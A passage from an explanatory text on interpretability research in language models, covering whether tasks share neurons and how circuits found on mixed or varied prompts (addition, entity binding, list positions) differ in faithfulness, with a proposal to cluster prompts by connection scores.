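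Neither check controls for the type of answer. Two arithmetic tasks both end in a number, and a neuron that makes certain numbers more likely as output could appear on both lists. The four domains are also much broader than a task such as "give the antonym". The study is good evidence that tasks of the same broad kind depend on some of the same neurons, but it leaves open how much of the sharing comes from the operation and how much from the form of the answer.

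### Clustering prompts by circuit

Han and colleagues made one list of neurons per task, which could hide differences between prompts for the same task. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows how this can happen with circuits. A circuit is a small set of model components and the connections between them that is enough to produce the model's behavior on a task. To find one, researchers usually score every connection on each prompt, average the scores over the prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections.

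Rai and colleagues ran this procedure on addition, on entity binding (reading which object is in which box, then naming the object in one of the boxes) and on an equal mixture of the two. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's preference for the correct answer that remains when only the circuit operates normally. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
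|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits fail on each other's task, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks works for both by combining them. Only 28% of its connections are in both single-task circuits, while 15% are only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. A faithful circuit therefore doesn't prove that all the prompts rely on one mechanism.

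The same problem can arise within a task. The researchers wrote variants of four tasks that changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and tested in three models whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts that ask about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts, but only 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. Circuits for positions further apart in the list shared fewer connections.

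Rai and colleagues therefore propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. They represent each prompt by its scores for all the connections and cluster these lists without using any task or variant labels. Two prompts are close if the same connections matter for their answers, even if their hidden states are far apart. The circuits found for different clusters had distinct patterns of faithfulness, which the researchers take to suggest different mechanisms but not to prove them.

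Prompts about the first and the eighth object require the same operation and the same kind of answer, and differ mainly in where the relevant information is. A model may still process them differently, so sorting by mechanism can put prompts that share a task in different groups. Prompts processed by different mechanisms could also produce similar final states.
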